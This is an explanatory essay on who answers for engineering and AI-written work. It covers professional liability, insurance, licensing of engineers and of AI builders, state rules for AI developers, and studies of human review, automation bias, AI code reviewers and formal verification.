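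The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for engineers. The institute, part of the trade association of US engineering firms, interviewed 21 people, including firm leaders, clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. They agreed that responsibility stays with the firm and its licensed engineers. The lawyers and insurers added that an AI error becomes a legal problem when it affects an engineering decision without proper review. Most interviewees have a stake in the present system, so their agreement that AI will not replace licensed engineers is weak evidence. Their account of who is liable now is more reliable because they deal with liability in their work.

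Under the standard of care, an engineer may owe nothing for an agent's subtle mistake that a careful engineer would have missed. Software suppliers commonly limit their own liability by contract, so the loss could stay with the building's owner or the people who were hurt.

The standard can also change. The ACEC Research Institute expects that lawyers may eventually challenge firms for failing to use AI to review a design. A firm that avoided AI out of caution might then have to defend that choice.

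If a firm is liable, its professional liability insurance normally pays up to a limit. If a design error costs $8 million to fix and the limit is $5 million, the firm owes the other $3 million. If the policy excludes AI-assisted work, the firm owes the whole $8 million, which would bankrupt many small firms. If each project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an error, losing the cover adds an average of $5,000 per project to the cost of using AI, which may be more than the cost of computing.

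The Legal 500 reports that insurers are examining how design firms use AI, and that a firm may have to explain how it checks the work and provide evidence. It advises firms to look for policy exclusions that affect AI-assisted services and to record, as the work proceeds, who checked each AI contribution and against what source. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the design, but it leaves the firm relying on memory in a lawsuit that may begin years later. Some firms probably don't keep such records. The lawyers Gonzales, McDonald and McMullin (2026) write that AI is already doing substantive work on construction projects, often without anyone considering liability.

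According to the ACEC Research Institute, some infrastructure owners now put AI clauses in their contracts, covering disclosure, approval, confidentiality or limits on sensitive projects. An engineer with no general ethical duty to disclose AI use may therefore be required by contract to do so.

Insurance can't restore an engineer's licence, but boards seldom revoke one. The California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (2026) reports the outcomes of the 449 complaint investigations it completed in the year to June 2026.

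| Outcome | Investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, sometimes with a warning | 269 | 60% |
| Referred for a citation | 163 | 36% |
| Referred for formal discipline | 17 | 4% |

Formal discipline ranges from a reproval to revocation of the license. Cases that ended in formal discipline took an average of 841 days, or about two years and four months, from the start of the investigation to the final decision. By the time a board ruled on an engineer's use of an AI tool, the tool would be long out of date. These investigations also start from complaints, so an engineer who sealed AI agents' designs without reading them could probably continue until something failed or a colleague reported it.

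### Where the rules stop

By the usual estimate, only about a fifth of US engineers have a licence. Many of the others work under the industrial exemption. In California, it covers engineering that manufacturers, utilities, research companies and other industrial firms do in connection with their own products, systems or services. Product liability law and safety regulation, among other laws, still apply to what these companies sell. California's exemption doesn't cover civil engineering, so a company can't use it to design the frame of its own data centre without a licensed engineer.

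NCEES first offered a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013. It held the exam five times for a total of 81 candidates, then decided to end it after April 2019. In 2017, 15 people took the software exam for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering (NSPE, 2018).

There were at least two reasons for this. Tim Miller, who ran exam services at NCEES, told NSPE that it was hard to get people to take an exam if state boards weren't regulating the profession. IEEE-USA InSight adds that candidates first had to pass the exam on engineering fundamentals, and many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. A software engineer who wants a licence can still take the computer engineering exam, but few employers have a legal reason to require one.

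Nobody needs an engineer's seal to release an AI model, so a company could let agents design, train and test a successor and release it without a licensed engineer looking at it. State law is beginning to place duties on the company instead. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require similar frameworks from January 2027, with incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois goes further. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers of leading-edge models to have independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

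An outside audit has one clear advantage over a seal, because the engineer who seals a design often works for the firm that made it. But an annual audit can't cover every design as a seal does, because a company might release several successors between audits. The duty also falls on the company, and no named engineer has to be able to answer questions about the model.

### Licensing the people who build AI

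The law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes putting that duty on individuals. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would train to a common standard, follow technical and ethical rules written by their own profession, and risk losing their livelihood if they fell short. Sharma's main example is the COVID-19 tools that AI developers rushed out for hospitals in 2020. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged none of them ready for patients. Sharma argues that such errors would be malpractice in a licensed profession. NSPE (2023) takes a similar view of anyone who designs, develops or oversees AI that directly affects public safety. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who might benefit if more work required a licence.

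| | Engineer's seal | Illinois audit | Sharma's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | A named engineer | The company | Each AI engineer |
| What it applies to | One design | A developer | A person's right to build commercial AI |
| When it applies | Before construction | Once a year from 2028 | Before and during the work |

Sharma thinks AI engineers often build bad systems because their employers tell them to. A licence could help. If someone overrules a North Carolina engineer's professional judgment and endangers the public, the engineer must notify the employer, the client and the regulators of the possible consequences, according to training material from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026). A similar duty would strengthen the position of a researcher who believed that a new model was unsafe. If all researchers had the same duty, the company couldn't easily replace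 that one with someone more obliging.

But Sharma acknowledges that even developers can't explain exactly how an AI system reaches its decisions, so nobody could pass California's question test for a model's internal workings. Regulators would have to test something else, such as whether the engineer can explain where the training data came from, which tests the model failed and why the company released it anyway. That seems workable, but it would be closer to approving a process than a design.

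Engineers also usually know what a building is for, and can look up the loads in a code. A general-purpose model has no such list, because customers find uses that its builders never considered, so it's hard to say what a competent engineer should have foreseen. Any exam would also go out of date quickly, because agents now write most of the code in the field. The software exam's failure is a weaker objection than it looks, since no one had to pass it to work as a software engineer, and people do take exams that their jobs require.

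A state licence might move the work elsewhere, because an AI company can train a model in another state or country much more easily than a developer can move an office block. Licensing would also keep some capable people out and could favour the largest companies, which can best afford the training and paperwork. Sharma wants the profession to police itself, which could be slow, judging by California's 841 days.

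Licensing would nevertheless change who designs an AI's successor, because a company could no longer remove the last person from the process when agents became cheaper. Agents could still do most of the work, but someone would have to be in responsible charge of the result, and what that required would depend on the rule. Under a rule like California's, a chief engineer who approved the main decisions and could answer for them might satisfy the law. Under one like North Carolina's, the engineer would have to be able to reproduce the model without AI. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so probably no one there could honestly sign under that rule.

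## Studies of human review: what a signature checks when AI does the work

A signature required by a state or a company makes the work safer only if the person who signs would notice a serious mistake, and noticing one takes time. An engineer with ten hours a week to review 20 code changes can spend half an hour on each. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024. If the number of changes rises as much, the reviewer will have less than four minutes for each, and would need 80 hours a week to keep spending half an hour on each.

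More errors get through even if the reviewer stays as careful as before:

errors missed = changes × share containing an error × share of errors the reviewer misses

If a tenth of the changes contain an error and the reviewer misses half of them, 20 changes let one error through and 160 let through eight. If a reviewer with four minutes misses nine errors in ten, about 14 get through. The agents would then have to make an error in only one change in 144 to bring the total back to one a week. (The error rates are invented.)

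Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the codebase before they merge. The company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service, and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Catching a third is useful because those bugs had got past the checks Anthropic had at the time, but the other two-thirds would still have reached customers. Anthropic published no count of false alarms, which use up engineers' time.

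### What happened to review at one company

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It counts their pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the shared code. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written. It was producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

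This table combines that growth with the review rates that He and colleagues report, setting the early 2025 volume at 100. The figures are approximate.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but only because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Almost nine-tenths of the extra pull requests went through with a silent approval or no human review. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, since good code needs no comment, but the median reviewer was now giving about twice as many. The share of pull requests that got an automated AI review rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

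Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught the problems people used to catch, or people may not have been catching many. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss unnoticed bugs and code that has become harder to maintain.

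When people did engage with AI-written changes, the changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code, but He and colleagues found no increase.

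### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who reads the work may trust it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. In the experiment behind *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public first made an identification by themselves, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their answer. Automation bias, measured as switching to the AI's wrong answer, occurred in 9.0 per cent of cases in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

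Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, behaved similarly in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They did better overall with AI but showed automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. They were reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether it was right or wrong. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but there may have been too few cases to detect an effect.

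These rates are low, but in both experiments people had formed their own view before they saw the machine's. Someone reviewing an agent's code usually starts from the finished work and has no earlier answer to defend. That reviewer is more likely to overlook an error than to follow wrong advice, and *What is Human in Judgment?* counted only the second kind of mistake.

A randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to review. Its 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Objecting also takes more effort than accepting in code review, where approving a change can take one click and rejecting it means explaining why.

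*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code alongside an AI-written review. The AI's review drew their attention to the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

Much of the older research comes from aviation and medicine, and it applies only partly to engineering review. Aviation studies found that people overlook problems that automated systems fail to flag, and a code reviewer could easily do the same. But a pilot may have only seconds to decide, while a reviewer can stop and run the code. Pathologists are a better comparison in one way, since they are professionals judging cases in their own field. But they look for known diseases, and a new design can fail in a way nobody has seen before.

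*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested people hired online who had no stake in the questions. Studies of professionals doing tasks from their own jobs found weak effects or none. An experienced engineer with enough time is probably less prone to automation bias than the laboratory results suggest, but none of these studies tested engineers who had to approve 160 changes in ten hours.

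### Seals on work that nobody reviewed

Engineers signed work they had not reviewed long before AI could do that work. *A Tough Lesson*, from PDH-Pro, a company that sells courses to engineers, describes a Kentucky engineer who sealed a plan by a drafting technician he did not supervise. He first heard of the project when someone asked him to sign. The penalty was a $5,000 fine and a 60-hour ethics course. PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Texas* lists improper use of the seal among the most frequent violations there, and says some engineers did it to save time and others under pressure from employers or clients. Its *Engineering Ethics in Practice* reports that signing documents without a proper review was one of the most common problems in New York from 2016 to 2025, and that some of the plans failed audits by New York City's Department of Buildings.

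Boards act on the cases they hear about, so these examples don't show how common the practice is. Someone looking at a sealed drawing can't tell whether the engineer read it, or even signed it. A son in Florida forged his engineer father's signature hundreds of times, according to ENR's *Florida Board*.

The penalties are also a weak financial incentive to review a design properly. If an engineer's time is worth $100 an hour, the Kentucky penalty came to about $11,000, including the hours spent on the course, while a 20-hour review costs $2,000. An engineer who considered only money would do better to sign without reading unless the chance of getting caught was above 18 per cent. Most engineers have better reasons to read what they sign, including the safety of the people who will use the building. But the temptation to skip the review grows as agents improve, because an unread design is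 less likely to contain a flaw that exposes the engineer who sealed it.

### Sampling, AI reviewers and tests

A company could have its engineers read a random sample of changes thoroughly instead of skimming all of them. If they check 60 changes and find no serious error, the true rate is very likely below 5 per cent, since a rate that high would produce a clean sample of 60 less than once in 20 tries. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would require reading about 3,000 changes without finding a serious error. Sampling can therefore measure common mistakes but not rare disasters, and it corrects nothing in the changes that nobody read. It is much better suited to software that a company can roll back the same day than to bridges.

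AI reviewers can read every code change. Yang and colleagues collected bugs that people had found and fixed, 1,000 from open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code. They gave AI agents the change that had introduced each bug and asked for a review, without mentioning that there was a bug. On the open-source code, the best agent named the bug in its first five comments 72 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a model five months older. It named 64 per cent of the bugs that people had found only after merging, so it would have caught many errors that the original reviewers missed. The test included only known bugs, so errors that neither people nor AI noticed would not affect the score.

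Agents did much worse on the private code, where more of the bugs depend on knowledge of the wider project. They also struggled with large changes. Yang and colleagues therefore advise developers to put more human and automated effort into reviewing complex changes.

An AI reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Two checkers that each miss 30 per cent of errors will together miss only 9 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 30 per cent if they miss the same errors. Yang and colleagues found that reviewing agents sometimes accepted misleading descriptions or code comments. When another agent has written both the code and its description, the reviewer can pick up that agent's misunderstanding from the description.

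*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the blind spots overlap. One AI review session found 57 per cent of the defects in five pieces of work, and a panel of three found 84 per cent. If the three had missed defects independently, they would have found about 92 per cent (1 − 0.43³). The sample is too small to measure the overlap precisely, and all five pieces came from the project that ran the test. Using a model from another company as the reviewer would probably reduce the overlap, though companies train their models on much of the same text.

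Tests can check code without anyone reading it. In property-based testing, a developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates many inputs to try to find one that breaks it. Anthropic has described an agent that writes such tests by itself, working out the rules from the names, comments and documentation in the code. If a comment is wrong, the agent may test for the wrong rule.

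*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code for 21 old bugs where a program broke a rule that its designers had intended. The model found 11 from the code alone and 20 when Anthropic also supplied the rule. The 11 may overstate how well the model finds bugs by reading code, because the newest models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing any code.

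### What a proof leaves to people

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs it tries. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense along the way, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof.

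Formal verification is now practical for some properties of real software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash or a memory error in 239 test programs built from these libraries. The work took a few weeks, whereas formal verification has usually taken experts years. The proofs assume a particular type of chip, a model of the Linux operating system and programs that do one thing at a time. They also cover only the stated properties, so a program could meet them all and still give wrong answers.

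Mathematicians already accept proofs that no person has read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of code, and that the organisation behind the proof checker Lean had "full confidence" in it after running the checker. The statement to be proved was short, and mathematicians had agreed on it for more than a century and a half, but nobody has written a comparable statement of what a payroll system should do.

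Such statements, called specifications, are easy to get wrong. For example, if the specification for a sorting program is only "the output is in ascending order", a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI made a false claim provable. Researchers asked it to translate the claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The AI's translation required x to be a whole number, but no whole-number power of 3 equals 5. Anything follows logically from a condition that can never be true, so a proof checker would accept a proof of the translated claim.

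Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5 per cent of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed the software's checks, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty AI-written specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that experts are needed, but the figures come from other researchers.

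Specialists make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports finding a wrong specification in encryption code that the company Cryspen had formally verified. Symbolic Software was in a dispute with Cryspen at the time. A proof may also leave out parts of a program. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a tester who ran a formally verified program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program itself, but found two bugs outside what the proofs covered.

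Proofs can still make a reviewer's job much smaller, because a specification may be a page long when the code is thousands of lines. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, people worked with Claude on the definitions and theorem statements, and Claude produced the proofs largely by itself. An engineer with four minutes might be able to check a short specification properly, but would still need to know what the software is for, just as the person checking the floor beam needs to know that the room is a library. New AI models are harder to check this way. Engineers could prove things about the code that trains or runs a model, but nobody knows how to write a specification for good judgment.

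### Signing without control

Some people would keep the signature even if the person who signs finds few errors, because it makes someone answerable for the result. An engineer who expects to answer for a design has a reason to ask for more tests or refuse to sign. If the design fails, the people it harms know whom to hold responsible, and a board can stop a careless engineer from signing another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so a signature might also make people read more carefully.

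The objection to requiring a signature is that it can make people take the blame for decisions they could not control. A reviewer at the company that He and colleagues studied did not set the target of doubling output, but had twice as many pull requests to review because of it. If a serious bug gets through, the approval carries the reviewer's name, not that of the executive who set the target. Blaming the reviewer would not prevent the next bug, because nobody can read more carefully without more time. Approving code without reading it may even make things worse if colleagues assume that someone has checked it.

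The signer's control over the work matters more here than the number of errors the signer finds. Gillum, the engineer of record for the Hyatt Regency, did not personally approve the fatal change to the walkways. But he ran the firm and could have made sure that its engineers checked such changes, so it seems fair that he answered for it. A junior programmer with 160 approvals to give has no such power. In licensed work, the law already bars an engineer without responsible charge from sealing the work, though an engineer who refuses may lose a client or a job. Employees who sign off on work inside a company often have no such protection.

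He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much of the code people review and how thoroughly, and suggest deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. Whoever makes those decisions could sign for them. Reviewers would then sign only what they had time to read, and could send back the rest without penalty. At half an hour per change, the engineer with ten hours a week would sign 20 of the 160 changes. The other 140 would go out under rules that a manager had signed, or wait until the company paid for more reviewers.
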